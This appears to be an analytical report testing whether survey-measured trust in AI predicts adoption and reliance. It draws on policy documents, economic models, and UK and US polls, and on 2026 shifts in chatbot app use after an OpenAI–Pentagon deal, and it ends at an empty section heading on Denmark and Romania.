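# Does surveyed trust in AI predict whether people adopt it and rely on it?

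## The claim that trust drives adoption, and what would test it

Surveyed trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far people say, in answer to a questionnaire, that they trust AI, its answers or its makers. Governments are interested in it chiefly because they want people and firms to use AI, and many of them believe that low trust holds adoption back, so that raising trust would raise adoption. This report calls that belief the trust premise. Adoption here means whether, and how often, a person or firm uses AI. The premise is plausible, but it is a claim about behaviour, and its proponents often support it with questionnaire answers, so it needs to be tested against what people do.

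### From rules to growth

The best-known version of the argument is in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which set out options for regulating AI in the EU. The Commission proposed an "ecosystem of trust", in which rules, above all for high-risk systems, would give citizens the confidence to take up AI and give companies legal certainty. It called trustworthiness a prerequisite for uptake and named lack of trust, alongside a lack of investment and skills, as a main factor holding AI back. It concluded that a clear regulatory framework would build trust among consumers and businesses "and therefore speed up the uptake of the technology". The EU has written similar aims into its laws on data protection and AI.

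The argument is that rules raise trust, trust raises adoption, and adoption brings economic and social gains. Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Good rules might not raise trust if nobody hears about them. People might trust a product but have no use for it. Offices might adopt a product widely without any rise in output.

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Government of Canada launched in June 2026, states all three links more fully. The government reasoned that Canadians must learn to use AI to benefit from it, and that they need to trust it to use it, so it promised "rules and safeguards that build and maintain trust". It aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and to help raise GDP by 3%, or nearly $200 billion. It described low AI literacy and low trust as "the binding constraints" on deeper use, citing a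 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems.

Other figures in the strategy fit this diagnosis less well. Canada ranks 15th in the world for the share of individuals who use AI, at 37%, far higher than it ranks for trust. Adoption lags among its small and medium-sized firms, about 8% of which have adopted AI, compared with 18% in France and 26% in Germany. The rankings may cover different sets of countries, and managers can distrust AI as much as anyone else. But if public distrust were the main obstacle, one would expect its effect to appear first among individuals, who can mostly decide for themselves whether to use AI.

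Proponents also appeal to precedent, especially aviation. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, called trust "an essential requirement" for regular reliance on a technology, as the journalist Lee (2026) reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. Teo said that without thousands of safety standards, neither passengers nor crew would board, and civil aviation would never have grown. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) reports that the risk of a fatal crash on a North American flight was about 1 in 25,000 in 1959, while in recent years the risk in the United States or the EU has been about 1 in 29 million. This is strong evidence that strict rules and large safety gains can go together. But flying also became cheaper and more useful over those decades, so the accident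 record alone can't show how much of the growth came from trust.

### When buyers cannot tell good systems from bad

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes the economic mechanism behind the premise. It considers used cars whose sellers know their quality and whose buyers do not, so that good cars and bad ones ("lemons") must sell at the same price. Suppose that quality varies evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times as much. At any price p within that range, only owners of cars worth p or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of p/2 and is worth three quarters of p to a buyer, so no buyer will pay p. No cars are sold at any price, although every car is worth more to the buyers than to its owner. Akerlof described several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees,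 brand names and licensing, and he allowed that government intervention might leave all parties better off.

A simpler example with a fixed price applies the idea to AI. Suppose a good system is worth 100 to its buyer, a bad one costs the buyer 60 in errors and damage, and both sell for 10. If 40% of the systems are good, one picked at random is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4. That is less than the price, so nobody who knows the odds buys, and the makers of good systems lose their customers too. Now suppose new rules remove half of the bad systems. Out of every 100 systems, 40 good ones and 30 bad ones remain, so 57% are good and a random pick is worth about 31. People buy, and they would still buy if complying with the rules raised the price to 20.

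The market would close again above a price of about 31, which is one way to read a warning from the research institute GovAI. GovAI supported the Commission's plans, and its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* granted that accidents and misuse could undermine the trust the industry needs, but it held that rules must be proportionate and flexible to avoid stifling innovation.

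In the example, the decision to buy depends on what share of systems buyers believe are good. At a price of 10, buying makes sense to anyone who thinks the share is above about 44%. A buyer who never hears of the new rules and still thinks it is 40% will not buy, even though she would now gain on average. If a publicity campaign instead persuaded people that 57% of systems were good while the true share was still 40%, trust and adoption would both rise, but buyers would lose an average of 6 per purchase.

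*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models how buyers might find this out, using a game in which users, developers and regulators each gradually copy whichever strategy does best in their group. A user gains b from a safe system and ε × b from an unsafe one, where ε can be negative. If y is the share of developers who build safely, users gain on average whenever y + ε(1 − y) is above zero. (With b at 100 and ε at −0.6, the average gain is the sum in the example above, before the price.) In the basic version, regulators always do better by cutting corners, because enforcement costs money and their funding is the same without it. No penalty on developers, however severe, changes that. Within limits, it helps if governments reward regulators who catch unsafe developers, or if users check a regulator's record and refuse the systems that a bad regulator oversees. But the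 model treats trusting and using as a single choice, so it assumes the link between trust and adoption and cannot test it.

An experiment comes closer to a test. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, paid 330 people to make 30 judgements each about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each one, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw accuracy labels, which exposed two thirds of the bad systems. Where six systems in ten were bad, the labels should have made delegation worthwhile when it otherwise wasn't. Participants used them to avoid bad systems and earned more, but did not delegate more often. A further group of 30 could see exactly which systems were good, but still delegated only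 about 58% of their judgements, losing roughly a fifth of what full delegation would have earned. The stakes were small, about ten pence for a correct answer, and some people may simply like to decide for themselves. Still, the trust premise requires better information to increase adoption, and here it improved people's choice of systems without doing so.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard definitions come from research on autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in Automation* and defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. Reliance, which older automation research calls dependence, is the behaviour of acting on what an AI system says or does, for example by changing one's answer to match it. Trust can lead people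 to intend to rely on a system, but they don't always act on that intention. An operator may trust the automation and mean to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. Lee and See concluded that trust guides reliance without completely determining it.

Reliance also differs from adoption, since someone may open a chatbot every morning and throw away half of what it produces. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice that an automated navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who refused to work with automated controllers and so lost much of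 the benefit.

Calibrated reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is different from relying on the system a moderate amount. Suppose a system gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and two users each accept 80 of the 100 answers. One accepts the 80 correct answers, while the other accepts 60 correct answers and all 20 wrong ones. Counting acceptances would not distinguish these users, and a survey of their trust might not either.

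### Three comparisons that can disagree

Much of the evidence on trust and use consists of correlations. A correlation (r) is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. Its square is the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so with a correlation of 0.3, trust would account for 9% of the variation in use.

Researchers can test whether people who trust AI more also use it more, whether use rises over time as trust rises, or whether countries with higher trust have higher use. These tests can give different answers, though people often treat them as one. In a hypothetical country, 30% of people use AI, and average trust is 60 out of 100 among users and 40 among non-users. Two years later, 60% use it, and average trust has fallen to 50 among users and 30 among non-users. Users trust AI more than non-users do in both years, yet average trust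 across the country has fallen from 46 to 42 while use has doubled.

Lee and See cite a finding that differences in social trust, meaning trust in other people, account for over 64% of the variation between countries in internet adoption, a correlation of about 0.8. But wealth, schooling and honest institutions could each raise both trust and adoption, so making a country's citizens more trusting might not bring any more of them online.

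Andargoli, Gholipour Fereidouni and Tajaddini (2026) face the same difficulty in *Is trust the missing lever in Australia's AI policy?*. Across 40 countries, they found that a one-unit rise in negative attitudes to science and technology was associated with about 15% less AI start-up activity. They recommend building public trust through enforceable standards, among other measures. But to measure attitudes they asked, for instance, whether science breaks down people's ideas of right and wrong. The study therefore doesn't directly measure trust in AI or everyday use of it, such as using a chatbot. Even with perfect measures, a comparison between countries wouldn't show whether changing Australians' attitudes would change what they do.

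Governments need an answer to that last question, so comparisons over time test the trust premise most directly. These comparisons are also imperfect, because AI systems improve and spread for reasons unrelated to trust. The most useful cases are therefore ones where a law or other event should have changed trust in one place but not in another.

### Why trust and behaviour may part

The plainest reason that trust may not predict adoption is that AI is more useful to some people than to others. In the example of good and bad systems, suppose a good one is worth 200 to one buyer. She will pay the price of 10 even if she thinks only 30% of systems are good, because the expected value is 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 60 = 18. Her neighbour may think nearly all systems are good but have no task for one. A survey question about trust measures, at best, how likely people think a system is to be good, not how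 much they would gain from using it.

The example also assumes that people can avoid AI without consequences. A customer whose bank answers queries only through a chatbot, or an employee whose manager expects AI-assisted work, can't easily refuse, so their distrust may lead to complaints rather than lower use. Employers can also forbid tools that their staff would willingly use. When employers require or forbid AI, a survey of employees measures the trust of people who are not making the decision.

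Checking output also affects whether AI is worth using. If a user can quickly spot and discard bad output, she may lose 5 instead of 60 from a bad system, and the original pool, with only 40% good systems, becomes worth 37. A programmer who runs every piece of generated code before keeping it is in roughly this position. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as reduced monitoring, within a model of repeated dealings between users and the makers of AI. On that definition, a user who comes back every day and checks every time combines heavy use with low trust. This report keeps Lee and See's definition because the newer one makes trust a kind of behaviour, but surveys of attitudes can easily miss how much users check.

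Using a technology may also lead people to trust it. In one study that Lee and See reviewed, pilots, who are used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Factory operators with experience of computer systems were also more willing to accept them. If use creates trust, users will report more trust than non-users even if trust never led anyone to adopt anything. A correlation between trust and use across individuals therefore cannot by itself show that trust drives adoption.

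Finally, the survey question may be too broad. Someone asked about "AI" may think of deepfakes or lost jobs, say she distrusts it, and go back to a translation app that she has never thought of as AI. Lee and See report that trust in people or institutions in general is not reliably related to trust in a particular person, and the same may well be true of AI in general and a particular AI tool. This is also a reason to be careful with surveys, such as a British one, in which people name distrust as the main barrier to their using AI.

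Even where trust affects the decision to adopt AI, average trust is the wrong quantity to watch. Adoption changes when someone crosses the point at which using AI seems worthwhile, which in the example was a belief that about 44% of systems are good. Suppose that, of 100 people, 50 sceptics think 20% of systems are good, 10 undecided people think 42% are, and 40 enthusiasts think 80% are. Only the enthusiasts adopt AI. A campaign that moved every sceptic from 20% to 40% would raise the average by 10 points but add no users. One that moved the undecided from 42% to 46% would raise the average by less than half a point but add 10 users, a quarter more than before. Likewise, a scandal that cut the enthusiasts' estimate from 80% to 60% would lower the average by 8 points without losing any users.

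## Britain: distrust named as the main barrier to use

The most direct British evidence for the trust premise comes from a survey by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, and the polling company Ipsos. Between 30 May and 4 June 2025, Ipsos questioned 3,727 UK adults about AI, including generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that write text or make images on request). Mökander, Puddick and colleagues (2025) concluded from the answers in *What the UK Thinks About AI* that the government should build "justified trust" in AI to speed up its adoption.

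People named lack of trust in AI content most often as a barrier to using generative AI, at 38%. Privacy followed at 32% and ethics at 28%, while only 15% named cost and 3% a lack of access to the tools. The low figures for cost and access support the idea that distrust limits use. Nearly half of UK adults had not used generative AI in the past year, and if few of them lacked money or access, something else must have kept them from using it. Distrust is also a sensible reason not to use generative AI, because the tools can produce false answers that sound plausible.

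Among working adults, 56% of non-users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at least weekly at work. We would expect this pattern if distrust discouraged use. The tables in Ipsos' *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* (2025) list 935 workers who never used AI at work and 361 weekly users. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points between groups of that size, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

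The sample was also unusually good, because Ipsos recruits its panel by writing to randomly selected addresses and gives a tablet and a data connection to people who have neither. Ordinary online polls miss many such people, which matters in a study of why people don't use a technology. Mökander and colleagues cite genetically modified crops as a precedent, since the market for them has stayed small in many countries because the public dislikes them.

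### Who names distrust

The Tony Blair Institute's press release, *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025), described distrust as "the main barrier to adoption" for 38% of people. That overstates the result. The five percentages above add up to 116, so people could name more than one barrier, and the 38% includes everyone who named distrust, whether or not it was their main barrier.

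Some of those 38% were already users. Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI* describes these as barriers that people face "when using or considering" generative AI, and Mökander and colleagues note that distrust of AI content is a significant concern even among weekly users. Distrust has not stopped the weekly users who name it as a barrier, but it may limit what they use AI for. For instance, someone might let a chatbot draft her emails but never ask it about her tax return. A count of users would not show that limit.

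Estimating how many users greater trust would add requires knowing how many people do not use AI but would if they trusted it. About 47 of every 100 adults do not use it. If distrust is equally common among users and non-users, about 18 of those 47 name distrust. Some of the 18 will also have other reasons, such as having no task for the tool. If half of them would not use AI even if they trusted it, greater trust could add about 9 users. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they show that the number could be far below the 38 in every 100 adults who name distrust.

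The age differences are harder to reconcile with the idea that distrust keeps people from using AI. Only 16% of people aged 16 to 24 saw AI as mainly a risk, compared with 41% of those aged 65 to 74, yet younger people named distrust of AI content as a barrier more often than older people did. Among those over 55, the most common barrier was a lack of interest. Older people also use AI less. In the Ipsos tables, about 77% of retired people never used it in their personal lives, compared with 13% of students.

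Mökander and colleagues suggest that younger users know AI's limitations better and have learned to work around them. If so, people name distrust as a barrier partly because they have experience with AI. The comparison between age groups doesn't rule out that distrust deters some people, since the more distrustful people within any age group may still use AI less. Distrust may also explain some of the lack of interest, because a person who expects poor answers has little reason to be curious. But a campaign to raise trust would have the least effect on retired people who simply do not want a chatbot, and they make up a large part of the non-users.

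### Optimism as the outcome

Mökander and colleagues also used regression to estimate how AI use and distrust relate to whether a person saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for society. With age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity held constant, people who used AI at least weekly were 20% more likely to see it as more of an opportunity. Those who named distrust as a barrier were 13% less likely to, even after allowing for how much they used AI.

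This analysis treats use as one of the causes of optimism. Testing whether trust leads people to use AI would require treating trust as a cause and use as the outcome, preferably with trust measured some months earlier. A person's opinion of what AI will do to society is also different from her trust in its answers. She might rely on a chatbot at work because it is good, and fear for other people's jobs for the same reason.

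The paper calls the relationship between use and optimism "potentially circular" and warns that its results are not evidence of what any policy would cause. Elsewhere it describes a self-reinforcing spiral in which trust leads to use and use leads to trust. If so, a government could start by raising either one, and giving people training and a useful tool might increase trust more than a trust campaign would increase use.

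### Trust and use in the same people

Enock and Margetts (2026) measured trust and use more directly in *Large Language Models in the UK*. In December 2025 they surveyed 2,002 UK adults about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Between 63% and 71% of people, depending on the topic, trusted the models' information at least somewhat on public services, elections, climate change, health and law. For advice on personal relationships, the figure was 38%.

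Weekly use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. Weekly users had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting the information, depending on the topic. Odds are the number of people who trust for each one who does not, so this does not mean that weekly users were 4.5 times as likely to trust. On legal matters, where the link was strongest, 69% of the whole sample trusted the models. Trust rates of about 80% among weekly users and 47% among everyone else would roughly fit both that total and the odds.

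About 68% of the sample used a model weekly. Of every 100 people, around 54 used one weekly and trusted it on legal matters, 14 used one weekly without trusting it, 15 trusted it but did not use one weekly, and 17 did neither. These figures are approximate because the published odds adjust for age and other traits. They correspond to a correlation of about 0.33, so trust would account for about 11% of the variation in weekly use, though some of that may reflect use leading to trust.

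Unlike the Ipsos sample, Enock and Margetts's sample includes few people who have never used a language model. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and 93% of their respondents had used one, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. Their results are therefore weak evidence about people who avoid AI altogether. Weekly use was nearly three times as common among their respondents as in the Tony Blair Institute's survey, yet the share who withheld trust on the five topics, 29% to 37%, was close to the 38% who named distrust as a barrier in that survey.

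Enock and Margetts also compared language models with other sources of information. People trusted them less than experts or online search, but more than newspapers and television and far more than social media. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source that is easy to reach and trusted enough over a better one that is harder to reach. For example, someone with a legal question at midnight might ask a chatbot rather than pay a solicitor they trust more. Most people were enthusiastic about the possible benefits (77%) and most were worried about the risks (70%), so at least 47% were both.

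### Whether laws would make people comfortable

In a survey commissioned in late 2024, 72% of 3,513 UK residents said that laws and regulation would increase their comfort with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey two years earlier, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). The institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, commissioned the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) did the fieldwork and drew the sample from a probability-based panel, according to its *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*. NatCen reported that people across the political spectrum shared the view.

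Nuala Polo, who leads the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on UK policy, told the technology news site TechRound that people who do not trust government policy to protect them are less likely to adopt new technologies.

But the 72% were predicting how they would feel under laws that did not yet exist. Agreeing is easy because each person can imagine the law they would like best, without considering that it might raise prices or lead companies to withdraw features. Their answers also don't show that they would notice a real law, believe it would be enforced or use AI more because of it. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people again after a law had passed and record how they used AI.

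Comfort with AI also involves more than deciding whether to use a product. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) covers eight uses of AI, and public debate about such uses often concerns systems that other people operate, for example to assess welfare claims. A claimant cannot adopt or refuse such a system. For these systems, the 72% is good evidence that people want legal protection, and a government might reasonably act on it whether or not people use chatbots more as a result.

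Chatbot use grew while Britain had no general AI law and still left AI to its existing regulators, sector by sector. Enock and Margetts note that 40% of respondents in the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey had used a language model. The figure in the BBC's study about a year later was 58%, though the two surveys are not strictly comparable. Use might have grown faster with a law, but millions of people started using chatbots without one.

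### From attitude to intention to purchase

Researchers have studied the link between trust and action for much longer in shopping and banking than in AI. *Consumer Trust*, by Khamitov, Rajavi and colleagues, combined 549 studies from 1970 to 2020, with almost 325,000 respondents in 71 countries. Trust in a brand, company or product had an average correlation of 0.43 with attitudes such as satisfaction, and 0.35 with outcomes that the researchers class as mainly behavioural. They suggest that behaviour depends more on other things, such as price and availability.

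Even the lower figure probably overstates how well trust predicts behaviour, because 249 of the 361 behavioural results measured purchase intention, which is what people say they will buy. Trust had a correlation of 0.38 with purchase intention and 0.26 with behavioural loyalty, such as buying the same brand again. It therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in loyalty. The loyalty figure is based on far fewer results, and the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.14 to 0.39. The link between trust and behavioural loyalty was stronger in recent studies, which gives the premise some support.

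Research on technology acceptance, or why people take up new systems, usually measures whether people intend to use a system rather than whether they do. *Who earns trust in online environments?* (Kuen, Westmattelmann and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies of online shopping, banking and health services, using data collected before 2020. Across 128 samples, trust in a technology had a correlation of 0.50 with the intention to use it. This is a strong result for a survey measure, but it varied so much between settings that the expected range for the true correlation in a new study was 0.07 to 0.78.

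The same paper found that people who believed safeguards such as legal rules, guarantees and certificates were in place trusted the technology more, with a correlation of 0.49. That supports the claim that rules can raise trust, provided people know about them. But familiarity from earlier use had a correlation of 0.52 with trust, about as strong as the link between trust and intention. This is what one would expect if using a technology were a main source of trust in it.

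People who intend to use something may not end up using it, because they forget, run out of time, find the price too high or keep to their old habits. This can greatly weaken the correlation between trust and use. Suppose trust correlates at 0.5 with the intention to use AI, intention correlates at 0.5 with actual use, and trust affects use only through intention. Trust and use would then correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, close to what Khamitov and colleagues found for behavioural loyalty.

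A correlation of 0.25 is weak but not trivial. If half the population trusts AI and half uses it, about 62% of those who trust it are users, compared with 38% of those who don't. Even if trust caused the whole gap, a policy that persuaded 10 people in every 100 to trust AI would add only between two and three users. If some of the gap exists because use creates trust, the policy would add fewer.

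## The United States: rising use with low trust

The British surveys compared people at a single moment, but American pollsters have repeated some questions over time, so we can check whether use in the United States rises when trust does.

The clearest series comes from two Quinnipiac University polls conducted by calling randomly chosen phone numbers. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers 1,562 adults in early April 2025, and *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,397 adults in late March 2026. The share who said they think they can trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time was 22% in the first poll and 21% in the second. Over the same year, the share who had used AI to research a topic they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%.

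With samples of this size, a change of less than about 4 points could easily be chance, so these polls show no clear change in trust. Some coverage reported this as a fall. The Decoder ran the headline *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, but the article itself describes the trust figures as "virtually unchanged".

The share of people who had never used AI fell from 33% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but the two figures come from different questions. In 2025, interviewers asked how often people used AI tools and offered "never" as an answer. In 2026, they read out a list of activities and recorded that someone had never used AI only if the person volunteered it. People are more likely to choose an answer they are offered, so part of the drop may come from the change of question.

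NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) also found rapid growth in use. The research organisation asked the same question about personal use three times in 2025, and the share answering "never" fell from 51% in April to 38% in November. It asked about trust only in November, when 50% of 1,090 adults had some or a lot of trust in information from AI. That is more than twice Quinnipiac's 21%, probably mostly because the two polls offered different answers. Someone who trusts AI "only some of the time" is outside Quinnipiac's 21% but might well tell NORC that they have "some" trust. The measured level of American trust therefore depends on the answer options, and only a repeated question can show whether trust has changed.

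### Two reports of falling trust

YouGov polled 1,287 adults in December 2025 and found that 35% used AI at least weekly and 31% trusted its information and recommendations. It called trust "low and declining". The evidence of decline was that 25% said their trust had decreased over the past year, while 21% said it had increased. The gap is small and relies on people's memory of how much they used to trust AI. YouGov (2026) found in February that 35% trusted AI, but that poll asked about AI in general, so the higher figure doesn't show a recovery.

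The polling company Morning Consult has tracked use and trust for longer. Laughlin (2026) wrote in the company's *The AI Trust Report* that trust was declining even as use rose, but the figures cover different periods. Chatbot use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. The trust series begins only in January 2025 and averages net trust across ten AI brands. Net trust is the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The average was 6.2 points in January 2025, 12.1 in October 2025 and 8.5 in April 2026. It was therefore higher at the end than at the start, and the decline covers only the last six months of the two-year rise in use.

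A second Morning Consult question does show a clear drop in trust. The share of adults who trust AI "a lot" or "some" fell from 44% in August 2025 to 37% in May 2026, and the share who do not trust it at all rose from 27% to 36%.

### Why falling trust does not refute the link

Trust can fall while use rises even if users trust AI more than non-users do, so trust might still matter in such a case. Suppose that in year 1, 40% of people use AI, and 50% of users and 20% of non-users trust it. Overall, 32% of people trust it. In year 2, 60% use it, but only 40% of users and 10% of non-users trust it, so overall trust falls to 28%.

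| Of every 100 people | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI and trust it | 20 | 24 |
| Use AI without trusting it | 20 | 36 |
| Trust AI without using it | 12 | 4 |
| Neither use nor trust it | 48 | 36 |

The correlation between trust and use barely changes, from about 0.32 in the first year to 0.33 in the second.

Trust could even have influenced who took up AI. Suppose nobody stopped using it, and the 20 new users were 8 of the 12 non-users who trusted it and 12 of the 48 who did not. Suppose 4 users then lost their trust after bad experiences. These changes would produce the second column exactly. Two thirds of the non-users who trusted AI would have started using it, compared with a quarter of those who did not, even though most of the new users did not trust it. If trust caused that gap, persuading 10 distrustful non-users to trust AI would have produced about 4 more users. But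 the same table could also arise if using AI led people to trust it and trust had no effect on who used it.

In US polls, people who use AI more often tend to trust it more. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 43% of people who used AI very often trusted its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 11% of those who never used it. NORC found that 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in AI, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used AI in their personal lives. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that in a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults in May 2026, daily users' answers differed from those of the country as a whole by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question.

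Based on NORC's figures, if each group had trusted AI as much in April 2025 as it did in November, the growth in use alone would have raised overall trust from about 43% to 50%. But Quinnipiac's trust figure did not rise over a similar period. Either existing users lost some of their trust, or many new users did not acquire the trust that earlier users had.

These polls count against a stronger version of the trust premise, in which adoption stalls until trust improves. Use grew quickly while trust in AI's answers did not change, so something other than rising trust drove most of the growth. Use might have grown faster if trust had risen, but no national survey series can show this.

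### Trust in answers, trust in companies and worry about society

The polls also measure different attitudes, and there is no reason to expect them all to affect use equally. People deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question should care mainly about whether its answer is likely to be right and useful. Trust in the company behind it matters when they hand over private data or fear that the company will slant the answers. Worry about AI's effects on society should matter least, because one person cannot save anyone's job or protect an election by not using AI. People who expect AI to threaten their jobs may even have more reason to learn to use it.

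Differences between generations fit this reasoning. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 26% of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 onwards) trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964). More of Generation Z also used AI for research (63% against 41%), although more of them expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities (81% against 66%). Laughlin reports lower net trust in AI brands among Generation Z (4.1) than among boomers (9.3). Views on jobs and brands would therefore have wrongly predicted that Generation Z used AI less. This doesn't prove that trust in answers is what matters, because younger and older people differ in many other ways that affect use.

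Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys with Bentley University, shows a similar difference between trust in businesses that use AI and opinions of what AI can do. The share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, though it remained above its 2023 and 2024 levels. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, about the same as in 2023. But opinions of AI's abilities have improved since 2023. The share who think it is worse than humans fell by 7 points for driving, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. Someone who thinks AI's advice has improved has a reason to use it more, even if they don't trust the businesses deploying it.

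The most recent poll in these series ran from 5 July to 1 August 2026. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of 5,154 adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, while confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%. The researchers recruited people online without a random sample, which may inflate the level of use. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (2026), reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), found that 49% used chatbots, but that figure excludes other AI tools. The growth in the Rutgers series is more credible than its level, since the sampling flaw probably affected both the 2024 and 2026 figures.

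Average confidence in the Rutgers series stayed flat, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. If this kind of confidence drove use, Republicans should have taken up AI faster. Quinnipiac's polls, which span about a year within that period, show no sign of this. Use of AI for research rose from 36% to 50% among Democrats and from 35% to 47% among Republicans, while trust in AI's information barely moved in either party. Each party's sample is small enough that the polls could miss a difference of several points in growth, but not a very large one.

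Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". That expectation is common, since 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Worry seems to deter few people, as 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% of all adults.

### From ChatGPT to Claude

A dispute in early 2026 gave people a reason to distrust OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and it lost its contract on Friday 27 February. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the deal contained the same core safeguards Anthropic had demanded. Some social media users still called for people to drop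 ChatGPT, and by Saturday Claude was the most downloaded app in the country, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Kara Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-data firm Sensor Tower. US removals of ChatGPT rose by 295% on the Saturday, while Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and a further 51% the next day. But the rise in removals may have started from a small number. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on a normal day, about four in a thousand did so on that Saturday. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were only 2% below the previous week's level, and its worldwide mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

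If the dispute drew users to Claude, the effect lasted for months. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from another app-data firm, puts Claude's share of daily users of US chatbot apps at 1.3% in December 2025, 16.6% in July 2026 and 14.4% in August. By August, Claude's downloads were 57% below their March high.

But Claude had started to climb Apple's US app store rankings before the dispute. Sensor Tower ranked it 124th on 28 January. EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* cites an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that it was 42nd on 8 February and in the top ten almost every day after that. Sensor Tower ranked it below the top ten on 22 February, but both accounts show it rising. ChatGPT's share of daily users had already fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, according to Apptopia's February brief, while Google's Gemini gained. Apptopia's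 March brief credited Claude's success largely to product improvements and advertising, and not necessarily to support for Anthropic's stand. None of these sources surveyed the people who installed Claude about whether they distrusted OpenAI.

Most new Claude users did not leave ChatGPT. Apptopia's June brief found that Claude's daily US users multiplied by twelve between January and May, while the share of Claude users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% to 65.8%. That share would have fallen sharply if most of the newcomers had quit ChatGPT. At most, about a third of them can have quit, and some of that third may never have used it. Apptopia's July brief found that people who had ChatGPT and then downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days.

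Surveyed trust in the companies predicted poorly which apps gained users. In Laughlin's figures, Anthropic's net trust rose by only 1.4 points in the year to April 2026, and nearly three quarters of adults had no opinion of the company. A poll of all adults could easily miss a change in trust among the few per cent who took up Claude. That explanation fits Meta AI less well. Its net trust fell by 5 points while Gemini's rose by 6, yet by August Meta AI had narrowly overtaken Gemini as the second most used chatbot app in the United States.

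Switching chatbots is also much easier than giving them up. Someone who dislikes OpenAI's military contract can install a similar product in a minute and lose very little, while someone who distrusts AI altogether has no such substitute and must give up whatever they were getting from it. Distrust of one company can therefore lead many users to switch without changing total use. Even if the dispute were proven to have affected Claude's popularity, that would be weak evidence about whether distrust keeps people away from AI.

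Total use did not drop when the dispute broke. The chatbot app market grew by 5% between February and March, according to Apptopia figures in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT loses ground as rivals gain share in U.S. chatbot market*. Daily US users later fell for three months in a row, to 13.9% below their May peak in August, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, which was being merged into another app. Apptopia asked whether this was a backlash against AI, but noted that the market was still growing, only more slowly. The decline began three months after the dispute and coincided with the school and university holidays, when students need chatbots less. App counts also miss people who use chatbots in a web browser. Autumn figures would help separate a seasonal dip from a backlash.

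## Denmark and Romania: similar trust, very different use

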